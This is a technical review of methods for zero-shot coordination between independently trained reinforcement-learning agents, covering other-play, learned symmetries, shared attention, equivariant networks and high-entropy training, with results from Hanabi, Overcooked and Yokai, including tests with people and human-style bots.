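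When the identity is the only symmetry left, other-play is the same as self-play, and each training run settles on one of the two codes. If half the runs choose each code, two agents from separate runs earn $(10.5 - 10)/2 = 0.25$ on average, which is less than Alice would get by quitting. The risk of using the lamp with a stranger is almost the same as in the equal-reward game, but other-play with exact symmetries no longer avoids it.

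Methods that train an agent to respond to random or less sophisticated partners do not find the wall either. According to Muglich and colleagues, Alice consistently ends up quitting under these methods. If Bob guesses at random, the 5 points Alice gives up to show him the pet are wasted.

### Relabellings that preserve only the best returns

Wang and Lawry's weaker symmetries must preserve the value of every policy, but need not preserve every component of a game. Muglich and colleagues relax the condition further with expected return symmetries, which are relabellings that need only turn the best self-play policies into equally good ones.

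The policies in their definition must also explore in a particular way. Let $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a)$ be the return that agent $i$ can expect after history $\tau^i$ if it takes action $a$ and everyone then follows $\pi$. A Boltzmann policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend on these values:

$$\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a')/\alpha\big)}$$

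The temperature $\alpha$ controls how often the agent takes worse actions. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the Boltzmann policies with the highest self-play return, and let $\Psi$ be the set of all relabellings of states, actions and observations, whether or not they preserve the game's rules. The expected return symmetries are

$$\Phi^{\text{ER}} = \{\phi \in \Psi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*\}$$

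They form a group, and Muglich and colleagues prove that it contains all the exact mappings.

In the unequal game, swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other, and both earn 10.5. The swap does not preserve every return, since a team that always switches the lamp on would lose its 0.01 under the swap. The 0.01 also makes the two codes' action probabilities differ slightly, so the swap satisfies the definition only approximately. But once other-play includes the swap, the lamp's value falls to about 0.25, and removing the wall becomes the best choice, with a value of 5.5.

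#### Why the policies must explore

The best policies in this game almost never remove the wall or quit, so a definition based only on their usual play would not restrict what a relabelling does to those actions. Adding random mistakes does not solve the problem. If Alice usually takes the best action and otherwise picks one at random, she removes the wall as often as she quits. Swapping the names of the two actions then leaves the return unchanged, so other-play would treat showing Bob the pet and ending the game as interchangeable.

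A Boltzmann policy removes the wall more often than it quits, because removing the wall yields 5.5 and quitting yields 1. Swapping the two actions therefore lowers the return, so the definition excludes the swap.

The loss may be hard to detect in practice. Muglich and colleagues used a temperature of 0.375 for this game, at which Alice would remove the wall about once in 600,000 moves if the action values were accurate. The search for each candidate symmetry ran for only 2,000 episodes.

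#### What makes a good set of relabellings

Muglich and colleagues want a set of relabellings whose equivalence classes are each varied enough to represent the partners an agent will meet. The members of a class should also be about equally good, because there is no reason to prepare for a partner that no sensible designer would deploy.

Other-play becomes self-play when the identity is the only mapping allowed, because the identity keeps every return the same but adds no variety. Allowing every possible rearrangement of policies gives the greatest variety, but most of those policies are poor, and the agent learns to play with a random partner.

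Exact mappings always meet the second demand because they preserve the return of every policy, but the policies in each class may differ little. Expected return symmetries can put quite different strategies in one class, but they guarantee equal returns only for the best self-play policies, and other-play may produce policies outside that group.

### Learning the relabellings by playing

Muglich and colleagues learn these symmetries from play alone, without reading the game's rules. For Hanabi, each simulated designer follows this procedure:

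1. Train six teams by self-play with different random seeds, then keep their networks fixed.
2. Choose two actions to swap, such as "hint red" and "hint blue". Both players use the same swap.
3. Train a neural network to relabel what the players observe, so that the fixed teams score as highly as possible with the swapped actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 64 randomly chosen swaps and keep the 11 relabellings with the highest scores.
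5. Train three teams by other-play with these relabellings and use the one with the highest return.

Step 3 can use the score as its target because the original teams are close to the best possible. No relabelling can improve on them by much, so a relabelling that keeps their score is approximately an expected return symmetry. The procedure ignores the relabelling of states, which does not affect how a policy acts.

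When the red and blue hint actions are swapped, the network could learn to exchange red and blue cards, stacks and hints in the observations, which gives an exact mapping. No exact mapping exists for a swap such as "play the first card" with "play the fifth card", but the network may still find a translation that lets good teams keep most of their score.

Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions and 190 possible swaps. Trying every combination of one swap for each player would take $190^2 = 36{,}100$ training runs, so both players share a swap and the search covers only 64.

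Independently learned relabellings may not form a group, so Muglich and colleagues train a second set. Training often applies a new relabelling between two earlier ones and rewards the team for scoring well after all three. A penalty also increases if applying the new relabelling twice fails to restore the original observation. Each of the 64 relabellings in this second set took 2.25 billion steps of play to train, or 144 billion in total.

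The learned relabellings form an approximate group. Muglich and colleagues applied them to six new teams, which scored about 24 with their original labels. One relabelling lowered the average to 23.32, two in a row to 22.16 and three to 20.94. Without the second round of training, the scores were 22.88, 21.10 and 20.36.

The Overcooked V2 experiments use a different search, which takes one player from each of two separately trained teams and learns a translation that lets the two players work together. This avoids choosing an action swap in advance, but it can succeed only if some of the training teams belong to the same equivalence class.

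### Results in four games

In Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues used independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent applies PPO separately. They trained five agents with each method and scored a game as zero if it ended with a third error.

| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
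| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned symmetries raised cross-play by 13 points over the exact ones, with almost no loss in self-play. Five agents form only ten pairs, but the difference is large. The score for the 120 permutations is much lower than some other papers report for other-play, so part of the gain may depend on the learner.

The extra benefit probably comes from conventions that colour permutations do not change, such as which card position a hint refers to. The best agent trained with learned symmetries consistently used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", while the best agent trained with colour permutations used a similar rule less consistently. Learned symmetries seem to have led separate runs to the same convention instead of removing conventions. A partner who linked rank hints to another card would still misread these agents.

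The equivalence classes also came close to meeting the second requirement. Policies trained with the learned symmetries averaged an other-play value of 23.59, and their relabelled copies averaged 23.34.

Muglich and colleagues also tried averaging each finished policy over its relabelled copies before testing it. With the 11 learned symmetries, this raised the median cross-play score of the agents trained on colour permutations from 8.14 to 9.91. It did not help plain IPPO agents, whose median stayed near 0.1 because their conventions were too different for averaging to make them compatible.

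In Overcooked V2, learned symmetries raised the mean cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. Plain IPPO agents either worked well with a partner from another run or failed badly, while agents trained with learned symmetries gave more even results. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from about 156 points to 12, but nearly all of that came from the fall in self-play. The higher cross-play score was still less than a tenth of what plain agents earned in self-play. The experiment covered one kitchen and is weak evidence that the method produces useful partners there.

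The three-lever game served as a check on the search, because its expected return symmetries are the same as its exact ones. Each of five simulated designers trained 20 teams and tried all $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations of relabellings for the two players' actions and observations. All five recovered exactly the six reorderings of the levers.

Muglich and colleagues report that learned symmetries can prevent the clash between codes in the cat and dog game, though they give no cross-play scores. Each designer trained ten self-play teams, kept three relabellings and then trained three teams with other-play.

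The method has two main acknowledged limits. Renaming actions and observations is not always enough, as the two-lever game shows, and success depends heavily on which self-play policies the search starts from. In the larger games, the search was also very sensitive to how the relabelling network was initialised, so the network was initialised to change nothing.

They suggest trying expected return symmetries in ad hoc teamwork, where SBA now uses exact mappings. The narrower guarantee could be a problem there, because SBA can relabel a mediocre training partner without harming its team, but a learned symmetry might make that partner play badly even with its own teammates.

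### Shared attention when every option looks alike

Some games have so many symmetries that other-play leaves agents with no basis for a choice. If two players must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards and cannot observe each other, other-play rules out conventions like "always pick green", so they pick at random and match one time in five.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) adds a signal that agents can use during the episode. People might coordinate by looking at a card and following each other's gaze. The paper's method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), lets agents do something similar by sharing their attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image influences an agent's network.

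MATE adds two parts to IPPO with other-play. At each step, every agent receives its partner's previous attention map as an extra layer of its own image. Since other-play gives the agents different labels, the program undoes the partner's relabelling $\phi^j$ and applies the agent's own $\phi^i$:

$$\tilde{A}^j_{t-1} = \phi^i\big((\phi^j)^{-1}(A^j_{t-1})\big)$$

If the partner attends to a card that one agent sees on the left and the other sees on the right, the map still points to the correct card.

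The second part is a training loss that makes attention settle on relevant objects. A detector lists these objects, such as the cards, and the program adds up each agent's attention on each one to get shares $p^i_t(e)$. It then trains agent $i$ to attend to whatever its partner will focus on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\log p^i_t(e)$$

The target $q^j_t$ gives the most weight to the partner's current focus and less to later ones. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an object the partner looks at now has weight 1 and one it will look at two steps later has weight 0.81. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights become about 0.55 and 0.45.

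#### Results and what the signal adds

In the Card Alignment Game, the players have seven steps to deliberate before privately choosing one of five cards. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they must lift each apple together. The third test is a kitchen in Overcooked V2 where only one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the first cook's actions.

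| Game | Plain IPPO, self-play | Plain IPPO, cross-play | MATE, self-play | MATE, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Alignment | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Overcooked V2 | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

In the card game, other-play alone stayed at chance in both self-play and cross-play. An earlier method that rewards agents for similar attention maps reached perfect self-play but only chance in cross-play. Removing any part of MATE also reduced cross-play to chance. Without other-play, agents returned to private conventions, and without the object loss, they exchanged maps that an unfamiliar partner could not interpret.

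This comparison gives MATE agents information that the others lack. Other-play agents in the card game cannot see which cards their partner points to while deliberating. If they could, they might use the rule for five or more levers: repeat a matching choice, and otherwise choose at random between the two options already chosen. Two players following that rule would fail only if they failed to match on the first step and on all seven later choices, which has probability $0.8 \times (1/2)^7$, or about 0.6%. MATE's result therefore shows that a channel between the players helps, but not that attention is the best signal to send through it.

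The foraging result is clearer because the agents can already see the whole grid. MATE agents converged on the same apple, while other-play agents focused on their own surroundings and often failed to agree on a target in time.

MATE's advantage in the kitchen is uncertain. Its cross-play score of 132.2 is within about one and a half standard errors of the scores for other-play (116.8, standard error 10.9) and a version of IPPO that strongly rewards random action (125.3, standard error 14.4). Shared attention could help only part of the time, because the program shared it only within the area that the receiving cook could see, and the cooks' fields of view overlapped for about 262 of the 400 steps.

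MATE needs the object detector only during training, but agents must keep exchanging attention maps when they meet. The agents' designers would have to agree on a common format and let a stranger's agent read part of their own agent's internal state. A human partner produces no such map, and the experiments included only AI partners.

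## Symmetric policies without relabelled experience

Other-play agents must learn to treat interchangeable options equally by playing many relabelled games, and they may never learn this completely. Two alternatives can avoid relabelled games. One builds the symmetry into the agent's network. The other is ordinary self-play with an unusually large bonus for random behaviour, and it holds the record for cross-play between seeds in two-player Hanabi.

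### What equivariance guarantees

A joint policy $\pi$ is equivariant if $\phi(\pi) = \pi$ for every equivalence mapping $\phi$. For each agent, this means

$$\pi^i(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi^i(a \mid \tau)$$

An equivariant player hints red in a given situation with the same probability that it hints green when red and green are exchanged. It can still use colours. For example, if it always hints the colour of its partner's playable card, it follows the same rule in both situations and gives different hints.

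As the analysis of other-play showed, relabelling the partner changes nothing for an equivariant team, so its other-play value equals its self-play return. Equivariance prevents miscoordination with relabelled copies of the same team, but not with other equivariant teams, such as one that links colour hints to a different card position. It also does not ensure good play, since choosing every action at random is equivariant but does very badly in Hanabi.

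### Averaging a policy over its copies

The symmetrizer turns any policy into an equivariant one by averaging its relabelled copies:

$$S(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} \phi(\pi)(a \mid \tau)$$

Because the mappings form a group, relabelling $S(\pi)$ only reorders the terms of the sum, so $S(\pi)$ is equivariant. If $\pi$ is already equivariant, all the terms are equal and the average leaves it unchanged. If the relabellings did not form a group, the average might not be equivariant.

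The average can be a much worse policy than the original. Take the game with two levers and two rounds, where a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. One player always pulls lever 1. The partner starts at random and then copies the first player's last pull, so the pair averages 0 in the first round and always scores 1 in the second. The only other relabelled version of the first player always pulls lever 2. Averaging the two gives a player who picks a lever at random in each round. The partner's copying worked because the first player repeated its pull, whichever lever that was. The averaged player repeats its pull only half the time, so the pair averages 0 in the second round as well.

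A player who tossed the coin once and kept to the result would have preserved it. That player follows the mixture $\pi_\Phi$ from the analysis of other-play, which gives more weight to the copies of the policy that fit the player's earlier actions. The symmetrizer instead gives every copy equal weight at every step.

### Building the symmetry into a network

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the lead researcher on expected return symmetries, applies this idea to neural networks. The method feeds a network every relabelled version of its input, undoes the relabelling on each output, and averages the outputs. In the paper's Hanabi agents, the outputs estimate how good each action is. Training adjusts the network's weights but not the relabelling or averaging, so the agent cannot prefer one colour, however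 long it trains.

Averaging over all 120 colour permutations would take a lot of computation, so the researchers used two smaller groups. One contains the five ways of shifting the colours along a cycle, and the other adds the five reversed orders. They also saved computation by averaging the agents' outputs only at test time, not during training. They trained some of these agents on relabelled data and took others that had already been trained by another method.

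At each step, the network produces one version of the agent's memory for each relabelled input, and Muglich and colleagues average these as well. This gave slightly better results than keeping only the memory for the original labels. However, shifting all the colours in an earlier observation along the cycle would not change the averaged memory, so the agent can use it to distinguish a past red hint from a green one only through the other things visible when the hint was given.

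The table shows what averaging over ten permutations did for finished agents.

| Agents | Cross-play, original | Cross-play, averaged | Games lost to a third error, original | Games lost to a third error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| IQL | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| OBL | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

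The gain for OBL could easily be noise (p between 0.08 and 0.10). The other three gains are larger, though SAD agents remained very poor partners, since averaging ten versions of a private code does not produce a shared one. There is also some doubt about the scoring, because the paper says a team scores zero after a third error, but its starting scores for SAD and other-play are identical to those of Hu and colleagues, who let teams keep their points.

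The gain for other-play agents shows that they still treated some colours differently even after training on all 120 permutations, because an equivariant policy would not have changed. Ten new agents that trained on only ten permutations and then had their outputs averaged scored 16.08, slightly above the 15.32 of the original other-play agents. In 2022 these scores were already well below those of OBL, which had come out a year earlier.

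Other researchers built equivariant networks to save data rather than to help strangers cooperate. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) applies one to agents that control the traffic lights at four junctions. Rotating the whole map by 90 degrees rotates the traffic at each junction and moves it to another junction, so one agent's best action, once rotated, becomes the best action for a different agent. No agent sees the whole map, so the agents exchange messages with their neighbours. Every layer of the network is constrained so that messages and actions rotate with the map.

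These networks learned effective policies in fewer steps than the same design without the constraint, both for the traffic lights and for drones that trap poachers. They also learned faster than networks that trained on rotated data. Van der Pol and colleagues did not pair agents from separate runs, so their results concern only sample efficiency. Their design becomes impractical for large groups of symmetries.

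### Paying agents to stay random

High-entropy training needs no list of symmetries. The entropy of a policy after history $\tau$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau)\log \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

A policy's entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it chooses uniformly at random. Reinforcement learners commonly get a small bonus for entropy so that they keep exploring. In 2025, Forkel and colleagues showed that a much larger bonus can stop agents from breaking symmetries.

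The three-option game shows why. If a partner's probability of playing A is $d$ higher than its probability of playing B, then A earns $4d$ more than B. In plain self-play, this advantage makes the other player favour A too, which raises the partner's advantage from A, and the pair drifts towards always playing A. The entropy bonus resists this drift. If the bonus has coefficient $\alpha$, training settles when each action's probability is proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(a)$ is its expected return. A given advantage therefore shifts the probabilities less when $\alpha$ is larger.

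The tipping point in this game is an $\alpha$ of about 1.1, below which a small shared preference for A grows and above which it dies out. With $\alpha = 1.2$, two players with no preference between A and B settle on a policy that plays C 44% of the time and A and B 28% each. That noisy policy earns only about 0.69, but C is its most probable action, so if the players always take their most probable action after training, they both choose C and earn 1.

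This last step, which Forkel and colleagues call greedifying the policy, lets them use a large bonus without deploying a random agent. It also means the underlying probabilities can still slightly favour one signal after training, as long as the most probable actions do not break a symmetry.

#### The theorem and its correction

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for $\alpha$ above which training ends in the same equivariant joint policy from any starting point.

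The proof treats the reward as a small perturbation of the bonus. With no reward, the only stationary point is the uniformly random policy. Adding a weak enough reward moves this point slightly without creating a second one, and a strong bonus brings every starting policy close to it. Relabelling a stationary point also gives a stationary point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, so the policy is equivariant.

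The uniqueness half of the theorem is the more useful one for coordination, because two runs that end in the same policy have all the same conventions, including which card position a colour hint refers to.

The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate adjustable number for every action after every history. This is impossible for a game as large as Hanabi, where a neural network has to share its weights across histories. The theorem also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper claimed to extend the result to finite steps with noisy gradient estimates, which is how programs learn in practice. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, though they still conjecture that it is true.

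The form of the bonus also matters. The theorem's bonus affects how randomly an agent acts in the situations it reaches, but does not reward it for reaching situations where it can act more randomly. The more familiar "maximum entropy" objective does both, which can backfire. Suppose that players of the three-option game who earn 2 get an extra round with ten worthless actions to choose from. Acting randomly in the extra round adds a lot of entropy, so a larger bonus gives the players more reason to agree on A or on B.

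#### Scores in Hanabi

The theorem does not specify how high $\alpha$ must be for a neural network, so Forkel and colleagues searched for a good value with IPPO. They then trained four new seeds at the chosen value, 0.05, to avoid reporting a lucky run from the search. The table gives scores for two players who always take their most probable action.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
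| IPPO, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| OBL, as reimplemented by Forkel and colleagues | 24.35 | 24.30 |

The best earlier method, an extension of OBL, had also scored 24.30 in cross-play. Raising one coefficient therefore closed a nine-point gap while lowering the self-play score by 0.03. Training one seed took a little over 40 hours on a GPU, compared with more than 240 for the six levels of OBL. The effect was even larger in bigger teams, with cross-play rising from 0.31 to 24.10 in four-player games.

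The result also depends on other settings. PPO estimates how good an action was partly from observed rewards and partly from its critic, and the parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, cross-play was 24.48 with $\lambda = 0.9$ but 7.94 with $\lambda = 0.5$, where the estimates rely heavily on the critic. This is probably because asymmetric errors in the critic make the policy's preferences asymmetric too. With $\lambda = 1$, which leaves out the critic's later predictions, both self-play and cross-play fell to 14.96. Networks without memory also needed a far higher $\alpha$ before separate runs became compatible.

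The Hanabi record has held up. Chirra and colleagues retested the high-entropy agents in November 2026 and measured 24.43 in cross-play, compared with 24.14 for their own best agents, which combine high-entropy training with a strategy that a language model wrote as code.

### Where high entropy fails

An agent that trains with a random partner learns to avoid plans that depend on the partner acting precisely. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the equal-reward cat and dog game in which removing the wall carries a 3-point penalty and either player can quit for a reward of 1. The best equivariant policy is for Alice to remove the wall, which returns 7, and agents trained with high entropy learned it. When Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty to 8, the same policy still returned 2, more than quitting, but the agents learned to quit.

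The resting-point formula explains the difference. With $\alpha = 8$, close to the values that worked in the first version, a Bob who can see the pet guesses correctly about 71% of the time, quits 23% of the time and guesses wrongly 6% of the time. He earns about 6.8 points on average instead of 10, so removing the wall is worth about 3.8 to Alice in the first version but −1.2 in the second, where she quits. A smaller $\alpha$ would make Bob reliable, but it would also let the pair settle on an arbitrary lamp code. Taking the most probable action after training cannot help, because Alice's most probable action is by then to quit.

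Their second counterexample is a one-round game with three options, in which a match on A or B earns 3, a match on C earns 2, and a mismatch earns nothing. High entropy removes any preference between A and B but leaves both more likely than C. The final players choose between A and B at random and earn 1.5 on average, although they could earn 2 by both choosing C.

Relabelling gives the right objective in this game, since other-play has its highest value at C, but a learner could still miss C for a similar reason. Against a partner who chooses all three options equally often, A earns 1 on average and C earns two thirds, so a learner that follows its immediate gain moves away from C.

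#### Yokai

The card game Yokai is a harder test. In the smaller version, players have to group nine face-down cards of three colours by colour on a grid. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Players can also end the game early, which scores much better if the cards are grouped correctly but fails if they are not. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the game, with agents that could see the colour of every card they had already looked at.

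| Training | Two players, self-play | Two players, cross-play | Three players, self-play | Three players, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IPPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

With two players, high entropy and other-play both helped a lot, but neither closed the gap. Other-play's lead in cross-play is uncertain because the high-entropy score has a standard error of 0.8. With three players, the high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first turn. Forkel and colleagues also found in their own two-player tests that the gap closed only once $\alpha$ was so high that the agents could no longer learn the game.

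Random moves are probably more damaging in Yokai than in Hanabi. In Yokai, one misplaced hint can make a game unwinnable, and careful preparation is pointless if a partner might end the game at any moment. A Hanabi team can recover from a wasted hint and survive two misplayed cards.

### What relabelling still offers

Relabelling works without a noisy partner. If Bob sees the pet, other-play allows him to guess correctly every time, so removing the wall keeps its full value. Relabelling also targets only the preferences that a known symmetry shows to be arbitrary, whereas an entropy bonus discourages all precise behaviour, even when it is useful.

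This approach requires someone to know the symmetries, and a partial list can be nearly useless. Ruhdorfer and colleagues used two kinds of symmetry in Yokai, colour permutations and grid rotations. The two-player cross-play score was 2.1 with colour permutations alone and 4.8 with rotations alone, the same as with both. A designer who carried over only the colour permutations that work in Hanabi would have missed the rotations. The study also left out reflections of the grid, which appear to preserve the rules as well.

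In practice, relabelling and the entropy bonus work best together. In two-player Yokai, other-play scored only 1.1 in cross-play with $\alpha = 0.01$, 4.8 with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0 with $\alpha = 0.08$. Wolski and colleagues also got better results from other-play with 0.05 than with 0.01 in all three network designs they tried. Part of the apparent benefit of relabelling in Yokai therefore comes from the entropy bonus, and a comparison of methods means little unless $\alpha$ is tuned separately for each. Neither technique gives the best Yokai score any longer. In the same two-player setting, Chirra and colleagues reached 7.3 in cross-play with policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote as code.

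High entropy can replace other-play but not symmetry-breaking augmentations, because it produces agents without arbitrary conventions and gives them no practice with partners who have some. An equivariant network might replace both. If the learner $\pi_A$ is equivariant, then for any fixed partner $\pi_j$

$$J(\pi_A, \phi^{-1}(\pi_j)) = J(\phi(\pi_A), \pi_j) = J(\pi_A, \pi_j)$$

so a learner that does well with one partner does equally well with every relabelled copy of it. In the game with ten levers and two rounds, such a network could train with a single partner that always pulls lever 3. Because it cannot prefer any lever in advance, it would have to pull at random first and copy the partner second, which earns the same 1.1 as the augmented learner.

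Muglich and colleagues suggested using their networks for ad hoc teamwork but left this to future work. The networks' averaged memory would be a handicap in that setting, because a learner that cannot remember whether its partner hinted red or green has trouble working out what the partner means by a red hint.

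## Results with other implementations, people and language models

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained by the same program from different random seeds, which Hu and colleagues called an easy proxy for coordination with people. A method may pass only because its code reaches the same solution on every run. Researchers have since compared these tests with results from other learners, altered code, human players and language models.

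### The learner underneath

Cross-play scores for other-play with Hanabi's 120 colour permutations varied across implementations. Hu and colleagues measured 15.32 on plain SAD and 22.07 on SAD with the auxiliary task, but Muglich and colleagues measured only 8.61 on IPPO.

Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Muglich and colleagues gave teams zero after a third error and Hu and colleagues let them keep their points. Training code and settings matter too. Without relabelling, IPPO scored 4.02 in the tests by Muglich and colleagues, and 15.63 when Chirra and colleagues tested agents that Forkel and colleagues had trained. Both groups of testers gave zero after a third error, so this rule does not explain why nominally the same learner's scores differed by more than 11 points.

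Relabelling improved all three learners, but their scores still differed, so a comparison with other-play depends heavily on who trained the baseline. The symmetries learned by Muglich and colleagues scored 21.64, which looks far better than other-play on IPPO but no better than other-play on the strongest version of SAD.

### Changing the code on purpose

In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues imitated independent designers by varying the code of other-play in Yokai, with IPPO as the learner.

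Wolski and colleagues started with three network designs, two with memory and one without, and two sizes of entropy bonus. They then varied eight other details: the balance between observed rewards and the critic's predictions, the learning-rate schedule, limits on gradient size, limits on changes to the critic, the initial weights, the number of hidden layers, the number of batches per update and the discount factor. This gave 22 implementations, each trained with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 that averaged less than 5 points in self-play.

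Among the other eleven, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the code therefore lowered scores hardly any more than changing the seed alone did. Wolski and colleagues tested only other-play and leave open whether the result holds for off-belief learning, Q-learning or other games.

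The test was also easier than it would be with truly independent teams. All 22 programs used the same learner, but separate teams might choose different ones, and the choice of learner made a large difference in Hanabi. They might also list different symmetries, and in Yokai an agent that trains without the grid rotations loses most of the benefit of other-play. Discarding weak implementations is reasonable, since a designer would notice an agent that cannot play with its own copy.

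The study also showed how a few bad runs can distort an average. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds produced weak agents, which took part in 18 of the 28 possible pairs. A researcher who trained only a few seeds could easily have misjudged the implementation.

Partners trained by a different method are a harder test. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) paired Hanabi agents from many sources, including hand-written programs. Other-play with the auxiliary task averaged 23.9 with itself, 23.0 with other runs of its own method and 16.4 with agents from other methods. The best OBL agent scored higher with itself (24.2) and with other runs of its own method (23.9), but lower with agents from other methods (13.5). The pool included several variants of SAD, which may favour the other-play agent because it is itself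 built on SAD.

### Playing Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues ran the first test of other-play with people in 2020. They recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so that a lucky deal could not favour either agent.

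| | Other-play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with people | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost to a third error | 45% | 85% |

The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If the agents were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about four times in a thousand. Teams kept their points after a third error, so stricter scoring would lower both averages.

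The two agents differed by about one point in cross-play, compared with 6.6 points with people. In cross-play, the self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, and the other-play population averaged 22.07. The comparison does not isolate the effect of relabelling, however, because Hu and colleagues trained the other-play agent themselves and downloaded the self-play agent from an earlier project.

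The average of 15.75 was only slightly higher than the score of about 15 that a hand-written agent designed to play well with people had reached in 2017. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people still regarded rule-based agents as better teammates than learned ones.

In a study by Siu and colleagues, 241 people played Hanabi with AI partners and then rated them. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent, and scores in self-play and cross-play were weak to moderate predictors. People liked an agent less when it seemed irrational. The researchers chose the other-play agent for the experiment partly because earlier work had found that it scored well with other AI agents but got poor ratings from people.

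People also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of Hanabi and two AI agents trained on human games played with unfamiliar players online. All the players had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not give them away. Both agents outscored the experts overall. The experts did better when their partner was another expert. Many of the experts usually play with people they know and discuss strategy after games, so they lose much of what they rely on when they play with strangers.

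Newer tests with people mostly use the cooking game Overcooked, where partners share a kitchen and can block each other. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games with agents trained for zero-shot coordination. Human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the study attributes to the players' differing experience. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with six kinds of agent and asked them whether each one adapted to them, behaved like a human or got in their way.

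### Artificial partners that play like people

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge around four bots that imitate human players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Each bot first learned to copy moves from recorded human games, then improved through self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the copied behaviour.

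The two-player bots' first choice matched the human player's move 63% of the time in games they had not seen. They also knew roughly as much about the cards they played as the human players did. Researchers must register an experiment in advance to get 1,000 games with the bots, which stay on the organisers' servers so that nobody can train against them.

These are the first two-player results:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
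|---|---|---|
| Human-style bots playing together | 22.76 | 23 |
| OBL | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of 1,858 human games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with IPPO | 10.16 | 14 |

Other-play's median is five points above its mean, so it usually did well and sometimes failed completely. If the games it finished averaged about 20, then roughly 30% ended with a third error. It scored higher than plain self-play but clearly lower than OBL, which also uses no human data. Its mean of 13.91 can't be compared with the 15.75 from 2020 because the partners and the scoring differ.

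The bots represent one community, since their games all come from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that they learn and combine. Members of a board-game club may play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues also say that the final check on the bots, having people play with them, has not been done.

Chirra and colleagues tested more agents with the two-player bots in November 2026. They added the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by Hanabi players that follows the basic H-group conventions.

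| Agents | Other seeds | Human-style bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a high entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, four levels, Q-learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL, six levels, IPPO | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The agents that scored highest in cross-play between seeds scored lowest with the human-style bots. High entropy did not improve on plain IPPO with these bots. It scored two points lower, but that difference is within the margin of error. The two versions of OBL differ by half a point across seeds and by nearly five points with the bots. Among competent Hanabi agents, cross-play scores between seeds are a weak predictor of how well an agent plays with human-style partners.

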